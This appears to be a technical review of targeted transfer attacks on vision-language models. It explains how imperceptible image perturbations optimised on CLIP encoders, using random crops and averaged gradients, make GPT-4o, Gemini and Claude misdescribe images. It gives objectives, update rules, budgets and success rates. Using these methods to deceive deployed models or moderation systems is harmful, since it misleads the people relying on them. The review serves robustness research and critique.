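# Attacks that align local image features on CLIP-style vision encoders: random crops, patch tokens and optimal transport

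## How vision-language models read images, and how one model's weakness carries to another

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes a picture and a written prompt and answers in text. GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude are closed-source, meaning that their makers sell access but do not release the weights, the numbers fixed by training. An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered slightly so that such a model misdescribes it. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong description. They adjust the pixels of a clean photograph (the source image) until freely downloadable image encoders give it nearly the same features as a second picture (the target image). They then show the altered photograph to a model that was not used in the calculation (the victim model), hoping that it will describe the target image. *AnyAttack* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024)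 gives the example of a landscape photograph that a model describes as violent or explicit, which could lead a content moderation system to remove it.

Until 2025, most of these attacks compared the two pictures using one summary vector for each. Newer attacks compare parts of the pictures: random crops, small squares, or clusters of squares that an optimal-transport calculation pairs up.

### From pixels to patch tokens

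Most of the encoders in this literature are vision transformers. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, to pieces of images instead of words. The network cuts an image of height H and width W into N = HW/P² square patches, each P pixels wide. A 224 by 224 pixel image, a common size in the attack experiments, yields 196 patches when P is 16 and 49 when P is 32. Each 16-pixel patch holds 768 numbers (16 × 16 pixels in three colours). A learned linear map turns those numbers into a vector of fixed length, and the network adds a second learned vector, the position embedding, which marks where the patch was in the image.

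The model adds one more vector, the class token (CLS), to the front of the sequence. This vector doesn't correspond to any patch. The sequence then passes through a stack of layers, 12 of them in the "Base" size. In each layer, self-attention lets every vector take in information from all the others, and a small network then processes each vector separately. The last layer outputs N + 1 vectors. The N that started as patches are the patch tokens. The class token, which has gathered information from the entire picture, serves as the global feature. Model names give the size and patch width, so ViT-B/32 is a Base vision transformer with 32-pixel patches.

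Attention mixes information from other patches into each patch token, so an output token describes more than its own square of the image. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Break the Visual Perception*, clustered the output tokens and found that tokens from the same object or region tend to fall into the same cluster.

### How CLIP learns

The attacker does the calculations on open models called surrogate encoders, which are usually versions of CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), released by OpenAI in 2021. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million captioned images from the internet. Each encoder ends in a linear map into a shared space, where cosine similarity measures how close two vectors are. It is the inner product of the vectors after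 both are scaled to length one, so 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they are at right angles.

The two encoders are trained to match pictures with their captions. A batch of N pictures and their N captions has N² possible pairings. Training raises the similarity of the N true pairs and lowers that of the N² − N false ones. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each step included more than a billion false pairings.

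Two details of this recipe matter for the attacks. First, the loss depends on one vector per picture, the global feature, so it trains patch tokens only through what they contribute to that vector. Second, Radford and colleagues altered the training pictures only by taking a random square crop of each, so CLIP learned from partial views paired with the caption for the full picture.

Other groups have since trained their own CLIPs on other datasets, and an attacker can use several at once. But *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) points out that OpenAI's CLIP models were used to filter the two billion image-text pairs of LAION-2B, a popular public training set, so the open replicas trained on it are closely tied to the original.

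### From the encoder to the language model

Wang and colleagues describe the typical vision-language model as three parts in sequence: an image encoder, a connecting module, and a large language model. The connecting module converts visual tokens into vectors that the language model can process alongside the prompt. The open model LLaVA uses linear layers for this, while BLIP-2, also open, uses a "Q-Former" that extracts the visual features most relevant to the text. For an image x and a prompt q, the model's answer is F(M(I(x)), q), where I is the encoder, M the connecting module, and F the language model.

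The language model never receives pixels, only information about the picture that has passed through I. If a perturbation makes I(x) resemble the features of another picture, the later parts of the model have no other source of information about the image to correct the error. In this account, the connector receives the grid of visual tokens, so there is good reason to suspect that an attack on the global feature alone leaves much of the relevant information untouched.

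That description comes from open models from 2023 and 2024. In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) list the architecture and training data of commercial models among the unknowns. We can only guess whether a given closed model contains anything like CLIP, and a successful attack is indirect evidence that it does.

### What the attacker knows, wants and may change

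*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Pang and colleagues, 2023) set out the assumptions that most later papers adopted. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute gradients through it, while one with black-box access can at most send inputs and read outputs. An untargeted attack succeeds if the answer is wrong in any way, while a targeted attack has to produce content that the attacker chose in advance. *Chain of Attack* (2024), which tested five open captioning and chat models, reports that getting large models to give unrelated answers is much easier than getting them to give the intended one. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret unless it is labelled as targeted or untargeted.

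The last assumption is the perturbation budget ε, which caps how much an attack may change each colour value of each pixel. It is usually 16 on the scale from 0 to 255, about 6% of the range. The cap applies to each value separately, so an attack may change all 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 colour picture by up to 16 at once.

A black-box attacker can either query the victim model repeatedly or transfer a perturbation from other models. In the query method that Zhao and colleagues tried, the attacker adds small random changes to the picture, checks how far each one shifts the victim's answer towards the target text, and combines 100 such trials into an estimate of the gradient. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation entirely on surrogate models, with no access to the victim, and then shows it the finished picture. *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies* (2024) cites two papers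 from 2016 for the observation that adversarial images made on one model can fool models the attacker had no access to. Zhao and colleagues note that the success of transfer depends heavily on how similar the surrogate and victim are.

### The attack as an optimisation, one step at a time

Jia, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment*, write the transfer attack as a constrained optimisation problem. With cosine similarity as the measure, a source image x, a target image y, a perturbation δ and surrogate encoders f₁ to fₘ, it reads:

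maximise over δ:  (1/m) · Σⱼ cos( fⱼ(x + δ), fⱼ(y) ),  subject to |δₖ| ≤ ε for every colour value k.

In whole-image matching, fⱼ returns the global feature. The methods that came later mostly keep this frame and change what goes into the cosine.

The standard way to solve it is a signed-gradient update, which the attacker repeats, typically for 100 to 500 rounds. Each round starts by computing g, the derivative of the average similarity with respect to every colour value. A positive entry in g means that brightening that value a little would bring the features closer to the target's. The attacker then keeps only the signs:

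δ ← clip( δ + α · sign(g), −ε, +ε ).

Each round moves every value up or down by the same small amount α, and the clip keeps the total change within the budget ε. A second clip keeps x + δ within the range of valid pixel values. *VisInject* (2026), an evaluation of attacks on vision-language models, states both clips explicitly. With α = 1 and ε = 16, a red value of 200 whose derivative stays positive rises to 201, then 202, and stops at 216 however many rounds remain. A red value that starts at 250 stops at 255, the highest valid value.

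Discarding the size of each derivative suits this kind of budget. If no value may move by more than α in one step, and the similarity is roughly linear over such a short distance, the best step moves every value by the full α in its favourable direction, even when its derivative is tiny.

For ViT-B/32, the attacker can adjust 150,528 values to steer a global feature of only 512 numbers, so a great many perturbations will reach a high similarity on the surrogate. Some exploit patterns that other vision models also respond to, while others exploit quirks of that one encoder, and the objective as written does not distinguish between the two.

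### Whole-image matching before 2025

Although the early results come from models that have long since been replaced, they set the baselines and show the problem clearly.

Zhao and colleagues tested two variants of their attack, AttackVLM, both of which used a random caption as the target for each clean photograph. One variant moved the photograph's CLIP feature towards the feature of the caption itself. The other moved it towards the feature of a picture that a text-to-image generator had made from the caption. With ViT-B/32 as the surrogate, the perturbed images reached a similarity to the caption of 0.570 with text matching and 0.302 with image matching. The generated pictures, which did show what the caption described, scored only 0.313, so the higher score from text matching probably reflects a quirk of the surrogate.

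Results on the victim models supported this. The scores below are the average similarity, measured with CLIP text encoders, between the victim's answer and the target caption at a budget of 8.

| Victim model | Clean image | Image-to-text | Image-to-image | Image-to-image plus queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.450 | 0.483 | 0.755 | 0.846 |
| UniDiffuser | 0.402 | 0.656 | 0.700 | 0.743 |
| Img2Prompt | 0.461 | 0.470 | 0.476 | 0.791 |
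| BLIP-2 | 0.452 | 0.483 | 0.543 | 0.638 |
| LLaVA | 0.388 | 0.397 | 0.400 | 0.542 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.417 | 0.443 | 0.522 | 0.614 |

Image-to-image matching did better on all six, and Zhao and colleagues attribute the weakness of image-to-text matching to overfitting. The image-to-text results for BLIP and BLIP-2 agree to three decimals on all five text encoders used for scoring, which looks like a copying slip, so one of those two comparisons is unreliable. Later work started from image-to-image matching. The table also shows that transfer was uneven. On LLaVA and Img2Prompt, the pure transfer attack barely changed the score from its clean value, and nearly all of the gain came from querying.

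*How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested commercial chatbots with SSA-CWA, an attack that combines two earlier techniques. The spectrum simulation attack (SSA) alters the input's frequency content during optimisation so that the perturbation does not depend on one exact version of the picture. The common weakness attack (CWA) searches for perturbations in a flat region of the loss for several surrogates together. On 100 images with a perturbation budget of 16, Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, misidentified the main object in 22%. The same images fooled GPT-4V in 45% of cases and Baidu's ERNIE Bot in 86%.

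The 22% is an untargeted success rate, though later papers often quote it alongside targeted ones. The attack pushed the image's features away from those of the original picture without aiming at a particular target, and any wrong main object counted as a success. Dong and colleagues also tried steering open vision-language models towards a chosen sentence. That version succeeded 10% of the time on Bard, but the test was still only whether the main object came out wrong. Using more surrogates seemed to help, but they checked this on only 20 images. Single encoders succeeded on 0% to 5% of them, pairs on 10% to 15%, and all three together on 20%, which is four images.

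In AnyAttack, Zhang and colleagues did most of the computation before the attack by training a decoder, a network that turns the CLIP feature of a target image into a perturbation. During training, they added each perturbation to an unrelated picture, passed the sum through the frozen encoder, and trained the decoder to bring the result closer to the target's feature than to those of the other pictures in the batch. This needs no labels, so they could run it for 520,000 steps on LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned images. The trained decoder produces a perturbation for a new target in one pass, instead of hundreds of gradient steps.

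Large-scale training alone did not ensure that AnyAttack transferred well between models. On a test in which a model judges whether a sentence fits a picture, AnyAttack scored 17.5% when CLIP ViT-B/32 was its only surrogate, below the 24.8% of the best rival method. It reached 44.8% once Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the decoder with two additional encoders. Against commercial models, this version scored 31% on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 38% on GPT-4o mini over 100 target images, compared with 0% and 2% for AttackVLM's image-to-image variant. These rates come from a test that is much easier to pass than one requiring the victim model to describe the target unprompted. The model received the picture together with the target's text and chose between "highly", "partially" and "not relevant", and either of the first two answers counted as success.

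Li and colleagues reported in 2025 that whole-image matching transferred poorly to the commercial models of the day. They scored the models' free descriptions of images, using two measures that most later papers share. The attack success rate at t (ASR at t) is the share of images for which a judge model rates the similarity between the victim model's captions of the perturbed image and the target image above t, on a scale from 0 to 1. Li and colleagues set t at 0.3. The keyword matching rate (KMR) is the share of images for which the victim's caption of the perturbed image contains at least a set fraction of the target's keywords, usually 0.25, 0.5 or 1. People write these keywords beforehand for each target image, such as "kid, eating, cake".

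## Matching random crops of the image

Li and colleagues examined what the failed whole-image attacks had in common and proposed M-Attack as a remedy. It keeps the earlier attacks' perturbation budget, signed-gradient update and cosine similarity, but adds a random crop. In each round, the attack cuts a rectangle out of the perturbed image, enlarges it to full size, and compares it with the target. Using several surrogate models at once, M-Attack succeeded on over 90% of images against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1.

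It isn't clear why such a small change helps so much. Li and colleagues believe that random crops add the target's content to the image in finer detail. A simpler explanation is that random crops, like other random changes to the input, keep the perturbation from relying on quirks of the surrogate encoders.

### What the failed attacks had in common

Li and colleagues plotted the cumulative distribution of the changes that earlier attacks had made to colour values. This curve shows the share of values that changed by a given amount or less. It nearly matched that of a uniform distribution, in which every change from −16 to +16 is equally common. They concluded that the earlier attacks had spread their changes evenly over the picture instead of concentrating them in the parts that carry meaning.

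That conclusion goes beyond what the plot shows. A cumulative distribution contains no information about where the changes are, so shuffling them to random places in the image would give exactly the same curve.

A near-uniform curve hints that the gradient gave most colour values no lasting direction. If a colour value's derivative flips sign at random from one round to the next, the value moves up or down one level each round, and the clip keeps it between −16 and +16. After a few hundred rounds, it is about equally likely to be at any of those 33 levels. If the derivative keeps its sign, the value reaches the limit after 16 rounds and stays there.

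M-Attack's own perturbations may not look very different on this measure. Li and colleagues report average sizes, measured by ℓ1 and ℓ2, of 0.030 and 0.036 for M-Attack, 0.036 and 0.041 for AttackVLM, and 0.059 and 0.060 for SSA-CWA. These appear to be the mean absolute change and the root-mean-square change on a scale from 0 to 1. If so, changes distributed uniformly up to 16/255 would give 0.031 and 0.036, almost exactly M-Attack's figures. M-Attack does make smaller changes than the other two attacks. But if its perturbations are better organised, the difference is probably in where the changes fall and how they fit together, which a plot of their sizes can't show.

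Li and colleagues also read the victim models' answers to the images on which the attack failed. Some answers were vague, calling the picture "blurry" without naming anything from the target. The paper's text puts the share of such answers at about 20%, but its table ranges from 6% to 76% of failures, depending on the attack and the victim model. They take the vague answers as a sign that the victim model detected something unusual but could not identify it. But a perturbation of up to 16 levels may leave visible grain, in which case "blurry" is a fairly accurate description. And where only 6% of failures were vague, vagueness explains very few of them. The abstract allows for a different kind of failure, in which the victim model ignores the perturbation altogether.

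In the slides for the published version, Li and colleagues add another explanation for the failures, "over-reliance on global similarity". Matching the whole image quickly raises similarity on the surrogate models and then has little left to improve there, whether or not the perturbation would transfer to another model. Their ablations support this explanation more directly than the others they offer.

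### One round of M-Attack

Each round begins with the current perturbed picture, x + δ. The attack draws a random rectangle covering between 50% and 100% of its area, with a controlled aspect ratio, and resizes the contents to the encoder's input size. On the target side there are two variants. In local-to-global matching the target image stays whole, while in local-to-local matching the attack takes a random crop of the target as well. Writing S for the random crop-and-resize of the source and T for whatever happens to the target, the quantity to maximise in that round is:

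(1/m) · Σⱼ cos( fⱼ(S(x + δ)), fⱼ(T(y)) ).

This is the formula for whole-image matching with S and T inserted, and the update is the same. The attack then draws a new crop and repeats these steps, for 300 rounds in the main experiments.

In M-Attack, "local" means that each fⱼ encodes a crop of the image. The output is still a global feature of that crop, and the attack does not use individual patch tokens.

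The derivative passes back through the resizing to the pixels inside the crop. Pixels outside it had no influence on the similarity, so their derivative is zero and they keep their current values until a later crop includes them. The perturbation covers the full picture, and each new crop includes any changes that earlier rounds made to its pixels. The attacker uses the crops only to compute the perturbation, and after the last round shows the victim model the full perturbed picture.

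Resizing a crop to the right input size also changes how much of the original picture each of the encoder's patches covers. Suppose the attack takes a crop 158 pixels wide in one round and 200 pixels wide in the next. It enlarges the narrower crop by a factor of about 1.42, so a 16-pixel patch covers about 11 pixels of the original picture. In the wider crop, the same patch covers about 14. The crop's position also shifts the boundaries between patches. A given pixel therefore lands in a different patch from round to round, at a different place within it and with different neighbours. As a result, a pattern that works only at one alignment with the patch grid soon stops being effective.

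### Overlap and new area

Li and colleagues state two conditions for the crops. Any two crops should overlap (x̂ᵢ ∩ x̂ⱼ ≠ ∅), so that different rounds work on shared regions and build up a consistent result. Two crops should also cover more of the image together than one does alone, so that the perturbation picks up varied detail.

The range of crop sizes nearly guarantees that any two crops overlap. On a 224-pixel picture, the smallest square crop is about 158 pixels a side, so even two such crops in opposite corners share a square of 92 by 92 pixels (158 + 158 − 224 = 92), about a third of each crop. Two crops must overlap if each is more than half as wide and more than half as tall as the picture, which is true of shapes reasonably close to a square. Other rectangles with half the picture's area might not overlap, since one could be the left half of the picture and the other the right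 half.

The first version of the paper states the condition on new area with "greater than or equal to", a small flaw because any two crops satisfy it, even identical ones. The strict "greater than" fits the explanation, but random cropping does not guarantee it. For example, a crop that covers the full picture contains every other crop, so combining it with them adds no new area. The algorithm does not check the conditions, so they are best read as a description of what random crops of this size usually do.

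### Why the changes gather in the centre

Crops of this size include pixels near the center of the image more often than pixels near its edges. If every crop is the smallest square, 158 pixels a side, its left edge can be at any of 67 positions (224 − 158 + 1), and so can its top edge, which makes 67 × 67 = 4,489 possible crops. With the columns numbered from 0 to 223, the leftmost crop ends at column 157 and the rightmost starts at column 66, so every crop includes columns 66 to 157. The same holds for the rows, so a central square of 92 by 92 pixels is included in every round. The pixel in the top left corner is in only one of the 4,489 possible crops.

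The table shows the share of these crops that include a pixel at each of several positions, and the average number of rounds, out of 300, in which that pixel can change.

| Pixel | Share of crops that include it | Average rounds out of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in the central square | 100% | 300 |
| Column 33, a middle row | 51% | 152 |
| Column 33, row 33 | 26% | 77 |
| Column 0, a middle row | 1.5% | 4.5 |
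| Corner | 0.02% | 0.07 |

With a step of one level, a pixel on the left edge that is included in four or five rounds can change by at most four or five levels. The corner pixel will probably never change. In the central square, changes accumulate over every round, and a pattern lasts only if it works for crops from all over the image.

Still, this is the extreme case, since the attack also draws larger crops. If it draws crop areas uniformly between 50% and 100% of the image and keeps the crops square, about one crop in fifty includes a given corner pixel, mostly because some crops are nearly as big as the image. Even with only the smallest crops, about nine pixels in ten are included in an average of 16 or more rounds, which is enough to use the full perturbation budget if the gradient keeps its sign. Coverage alone explains why the changes fade towards the edges and corners, but not a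 strong concentration within the broad middle of the image.

M-Attack draws its crops without regard to what the picture shows, so the cropping does not explain a preference for meaningful content, although the abstract describes the attack as concentrating its changes on "semantically rich areas". A photograph with a dog in the bottom left corner gets the same pattern of coverage as one with a dog in the middle. Photographers tend to put the subject near the centre, so a bias towards the middle will often look like a bias towards the subject. To separate the two, an experimenter could use photographs with off-centre subjects, or let the crops wrap around the edges so that they cover every pixel equally often.

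### Which of the two crops matters

Li and colleagues compared all four combinations of cropped and whole images. Their reported success rates for three of these combinations are below.

| Source image | Target image | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop | Crop | 95% | 78% | 26% |
| Crop | Whole | 93% | 83% | 22% |
| Whole | Whole | 5% | 5% | 1% |

The remaining combination, global-to-local, leaves the source whole and crops only the target. Li and colleagues report its results only in a chart without numbers, which shows that most of the attacks failed. M-Attack therefore needs the source crop but works almost as well without the target crop.

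With 100 pairs of images, each percentage point is one image. The gap between 5 and 95 is too large to need a significance test. Cropping the target instead of leaving it whole changes the result by only two images on GPT-4o, five on Gemini and four on Claude, and not always in the same direction. The main text and appendix of the first version also give conflicting results for which variant does better on Claude 3.5. I would not conclude from these differences that either variant is better.

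Whole-image matching also reached the highest similarity on the surrogate encoders but transferred worst, which is a sign of overfitting. AttackVLM's image-to-text variant showed the same pattern. Random crops make matching on the surrogates harder, so the similarity rises more slowly and ends lower. The attack's success on other models depends on how much of the gain carries over to them, which the surrogate's score can't measure. A low similarity isn't useful in itself, since the clean photograph's is lower still.

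Li and colleagues then replaced the crop with other random changes to the source image. Rotation and translation (shifting the picture sideways or up and down) gave decent results. Colour jitter, which randomly varies properties such as brightness and contrast, did much worse. Li and colleagues point out that rotating or shifting a picture pushes some of it out of the frame, so the encoder still receives only a partial view, whereas colour jitter leaves the whole scene in place. They take this as evidence that partial views matter and that ordinary augmentation is not enough.

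### Target content or less overfitting

The semantic explanation starts from the assumption that victim models trained on different data and by different methods all learn to identify the main objects in a picture, as Li and colleagues argue in the first version of the abstract. Any such model should then pick up recognisable pieces of the target in a perturbation. When an attack matches only whole images, a diffuse pattern with no such pieces can score well on the surrogate. A perturbation that has to resemble the target from every large crop can't depend on one pattern spread across the entire frame, which should favour recognisable content in many places.

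The word "augmentation" comes from ordinary training, where random changes to the pictures stop a network from memorising accidental details. An attack trains the perturbation instead of a network, and the surrogate takes the place of the training data. Random crops of the source serve the same purpose here, because only patterns that survive many views can keep growing. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, the 2026 successor to M-Attack, fits this reading closely because it defines the objective as an average over random local transformations of the source.

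Other recent attacks use similar local or multi-scale operations but explain them without reference to the content of a target image, though they don't prove anything about M-Attack. *Leveraging Spatial Invariance to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (Zhou, 2025) shrinks the image to several scales and places the copies at random positions. Its stated purpose is to make the perturbation more diverse by activating different behaviour in the network at different positions and scales. *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Local Perturbation Augmentation* (Mi, 2026) applies augmentation to local perturbations and presents this as a way to reduce overfitting to the surrogate model.

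A short calculation makes the augmentation reading more convincing. For a single encoder, let u and v be the feature vectors of a random source crop and a random target crop, both scaled to length one, so that their cosine similarity is u · v. If the attack draws the two crops independently, the average of this similarity over all possible pairs is:

average of (u · v) = (average of u) · (average of v).

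The target does not change during the attack, so the average of v is a fixed vector. Over many rounds, cropping the target therefore has the same effect as aiming at a fixed vector slightly different from that of the whole target image. Global-to-local matching is whole-image matching with this new target vector, which explains why it fails too. Local-to-local matching is local-to-global matching with the same new target vector, which explains why the two score about the same.

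The calculation describes M-Attack's objective but not the exact path of the attack, because each update uses a single pair of crops and keeps only the signs of the derivative. It shows that when the crops are independent, the objective pulls every source crop, on average, towards the same summary of the target. The objective therefore doesn't match particular parts of the source to particular parts of the target. For example, it doesn't reward putting the target's dog in one source crop and its ball in another.

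The best evidence against the augmentation reading is the failure of colour jitter, which should have helped more if any random alteration would do. SSA-CWA provides similar evidence, since it varies the frequency content of the whole image during optimisation and still reached only 9% on GPT-4o in Li and colleagues' comparison. But augmentation could still explain the benefit of cropping if some augmentations work better than others. Colour jitter leaves every pixel in the same patch with the same neighbours, while cropping, rotation and translation all move the perturbation relative to the encoder's patch grid, and a quirk of one vision transformer may well depend on that alignment. The experiment compares alterations that both move the perturbation and hide part of the image with one that does neither, so it doesn't separate the two effects.

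A cleaner experiment would separate the two explanations. One version of the attack could move or slightly rescale the whole picture on a larger canvas, so that the encoder always receives all of it but the patch boundaries change. If this version transferred as well as M-Attack, that would favour reduced overfitting to the patch grid. Another version could hide random parts of the picture without moving the rest. If this one transferred as well as M-Attack, that would favour Li and colleagues' view that the benefit comes from partial views.

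The two explanations can also both be true. Augmentation may stop the optimiser from relying on quirks of the surrogate, and it may then rely on recognisable target content instead. The evidence so far better supports the role of augmentation, since cropping the source accounts for nearly all of the benefit and cropping the target hardly matters. There is much less evidence that M-Attack transfers fine local details from the target.

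### The formal argument, before and after publication

The first version of the paper, from March 2025, includes a proposition, with a sketch of a proof, that pairing local pieces of two images can align them with a smaller distance between features than comparing one vector for each whole image. The proposition involves only the encoder that computes the features, so it can't by itself explain why a perturbation transfers to another model. It also fits M-Attack loosely, because M-Attack pairs crops at random instead of searching for good pairings.

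In the version published at NeurIPS 2025, Li and colleagues make a stronger claim and shift the emphasis from an observation about what vision models have in common to a theoretical result about the attack. They acknowledge in the abstract that earlier work had used simple source-target matching, but claim to be the first to give "a tight analysis" that connects the optimisation of the perturbation with semantics. They also drop the abstract's sentence about all models learning to identify core objects, and add "inter-model transferability" to the things that local detail is meant to ensure.

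A link between optimisation and semantics would be useful, but it would not settle which of the two explanations is right unless it also covered the victim model. To predict transfer, a theory has to explain which features of the surrogate other models share and why cropping favours them. For closed-source models, any claim about shared features remains an assumption that only experiments can test.

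Averaging the objective over all crops would give each update a steady direction, but M-Attack estimates that average from a single crop per round. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* reports that even heavily overlapping crops can produce nearly orthogonal gradients.

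## Why crop gradients disagree, and what averaging them does

That measurement comes from mostly the same team that built M-Attack. In February 2026 they published *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, which introduces M-Attack-V2, and by October they had added tests on newer models. They argue that M-Attack has a sensible objective but estimates its gradient badly. M-Attack-V2 averages several crops per round instead of using one, aims at a steadier target and adds momentum. It transfers better than M-Attack but also does many times more computation, and the published comparisons don't fully separate the effect of the extra computation from that of the changes in method.

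### How little two crops agree

The team stopped the attack at a fixed round, drew pairs of random crops from the same perturbed image, and measured the cosine similarity between each pair's gradients. They compared this with the crops' intersection over union (IoU), the area the two crops share divided by the total area they cover. Averaged over 200 runs, the similarity dropped quickly as the overlap shrank, falling below 0.1 once the IoU was under 0.8.

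An IoU of 0.8 is a lot of overlap. Two square crops 200 pixels wide have that IoU when one is 22 pixels to the side of the other, or 11 pixels across and 11 down. Most pairs of M-Attack crops overlap less than this. If the attack draws crop areas uniformly between 50% and 100% of the picture, 45% of pairs differ so much in size that their IoU stays under 0.8 even when the smaller crop lies entirely inside the larger one. Many other pairs fall below 0.8 because the crops are in different positions. The team also compared the gradients of successive rounds during M-Attack and found that their similarity was almost zero.

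When two crops' gradients have a similarity of zero, a small step along one leaves the other crop's match with the target unchanged, to a first approximation. Successive rounds of M-Attack therefore mostly don't undo each other's progress, but each round does little to improve the match for any crop except its own.

### The patch grid

The team attributes the disagreement mainly to the fixed grid along which a vision transformer cuts its input. A learned linear map turns each patch's pixel values p into a vector z = Wp + b, so the gradient of the similarity with respect to p is Wᵀ times its gradient with respect to z. Each pixel's gradient therefore depends on the column of W for its position in the patch. If the image shifts five pixels to the left, each pixel uses a different column, and some pixels cross into a neighbouring patch. Self-attention then spreads the effects of these changes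 to every other token.

The gradients are also spiky, with much of the total magnitude in a few places in the image. Two crops can therefore have very different gradients because one leaves out a handful of pixels.

For comparison, the team computed gradient maps for ResNet-50, an older convolutional network that slides small, overlapping filters across the picture. When two crops shared most of their pixels, ResNet-50's map stayed much the same, while the transformer's changed sharply. In the single-crop example, the area with the strongest gradients in the transformer's map moved from the centre right to the lower left.

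This fits the explanation but doesn't isolate the grid, because ResNet-50 lacks self-attention as well as a patch grid. A more direct test would shift the picture without resizing it, using one encoder at a time. With 16-pixel patches, a shift of 16 or 32 pixels leaves every pixel in the same position within a patch. If the grid causes the disagreement, the similarity should be low between those shifts and recover at them, though perhaps not fully, because the position embeddings would still differ.

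A shift of a few pixels changes the gradient this much, which also makes it more plausible that cropping helps M-Attack partly by preventing overfitting to the grid.

### Source crops and target crops

M-Attack treats its source and target crops alike, but *Pushing the Frontier* points out that they have different effects. Cropping the source changes the view of the image that the attacker is editing, while cropping the target only changes the feature vector that the attack aims at from round to round.

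The team therefore rewrites the objective with separate roles for the two sides:

minimise over δ: the average over T and y of L( f(T(x + δ)), y ), subject to |δₖ| ≤ ε for every colour value k.

Here T is a random crop-and-resize of the source, y is a random feature vector that represents the target's content, and L is a loss that falls as the two features become more similar.

On average, cropping the target is equivalent to aiming at one fixed vector, as the previous section showed, so drawing a new target crop every round mainly adds noise. This supports the team's case for transforming the target more mildly than the source.

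### Averaging ten crops

On the source side, M-Attack-V2 draws K independent crops in each round and averages their gradients:

ḡ = (1/K) · (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_K).

Averaging the gradients from K crops is called multi-crop alignment, and the main experiments use K = 10. The average has the same expected value as a single crop's gradient, so averaging reduces the random error without changing the objective.

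Their first theorem bounds that error. Let μ be the expected gradient, σ² the average squared distance of one crop's gradient from μ, and ρ̄ the average correlation between the deviations of two crops from μ. Then:

variance of ḡ ≤ σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K) · ρ̄ · σ².

The first term falls as K grows, while the second approaches ρ̄σ². If ρ̄ is 0.05, as an illustration, averaging ten crops leaves at most 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 14.5% of the single-crop variance. The table also shows the case with no correlation.

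| Crops per round (K) | Variance left, ρ̄ = 0.05 | Variance left, ρ̄ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 24% | 20% |
| 10 | 14.5% | 10% |
| 40 | 7.4% | 2.5% |
| 100 | 6.0% | 1% |

The theorem assumes that all the crops come from the same distribution. The paper says that ρ̄ can't be zero because all the crops come from the same picture, but that doesn't follow. For a given picture and a fixed target, μ already includes everything the crops have in common, so the deviations of independently drawn crops are uncorrelated and the variance is exactly σ²/K. The proof also uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to separate the correlation from the lengths of the deviations, which isn't valid in general. The bound still holds for independent crops and a fixed target, but it is looser than necessary.

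The target views can still set a floor on the error in the averaged gradient. M-Attack-V2 draws its target views once per round and uses them for all K crops, so an unusual target view shifts all K gradients in the same direction. Averaging over more source crops cannot remove this shared error.

The measurements agree with simple averaging. Suppose each crop's gradient consists of a part common to all crops and a random part of its own, and the common part makes up a share c of the squared length. Two single-crop gradients then have a similarity of about c, and two averages of K crops have a similarity of about:

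Kc / (1 + (K − 1)c).

M-Attack-V2 reports that the similarity between successive rounds rose to about 0.2. With K = 10, the formula gives 0.2 when c is about 0.025, which would look close to zero on a chart of single-crop gradients. Averaging alone could account for the rise, though M-Attack-V2 also changes other things.

Two other results suggest that M-Attack-V2's updates are steadier. The average change to a colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.038 for M-Attack-V2 and 0.030 for M-Attack, so M-Attack-V2 pushes more values towards the limit, though some of that could come from its different update rule. When the step size was cut from a full colour level to a quarter of one, M-Attack's success rate on one commercial model fell from 87% to 46%, while M-Attack-V2's fell only from 95% to 90%. With quarter-level steps, a colour value would typically move about four levels in 300 rounds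 if the steps had random signs, but would reach the limit of 16 levels after 64 rounds if they kept the same direction.

The theorem concerns how accurately an attacker estimates the average gradient on the surrogate encoders, not whether the perturbation transfers to other models. Even if infinitely many crops made the estimate perfect, the perturbation could still fail on a victim model that uses different features.

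### Why diverse crops still help

M-Attack's success seemed to depend on varied crops, whereas its successor treats the disagreement between crops as a problem. Both can be right, because the varied crops define the objective of matching the target from many different views, and their gradients disagree because each one estimates that objective from a single view, which introduces error.

Low variance can't be the only goal. Whole-image matching uses the same view in every round, so its gradient has no crop noise, yet it transferred worst in the tests by Li and colleagues. Making all the crops nearly identical would reduce the noise, but it would also return the attack to whole-image matching. M-Attack-V2 instead keeps the random source crops and averages their gradients.

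The new measurements undermine part of the explanation for M-Attack. Li and colleagues wrote that the area shared by two consecutive crops "ensures consistent semantics" between rounds. But if crops that share most of their pixels can have nearly orthogonal gradients, overlap alone doesn't ensure much consistency.

M-Attack can still build up a consistent pattern over hundreds of rounds. In the simple model above, the common parts of the gradients add up in proportion to the number of rounds, while the random parts grow only with the square root of that number. With c = 0.025, the common part overtakes the random part after about 39 rounds and is nearly three times as large after 300. These numbers are rough, because the real attack keeps only the signs of the gradient, clips the result and changes the picture as it goes. But they show how M-Attack could succeed so often with gradients that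 look unrelated from one round to the next.

The two papers already partly agreed about the target. Li and colleagues called new area "essential" for source crops but found that the target sometimes needs a consistent selection.

### Extra target images

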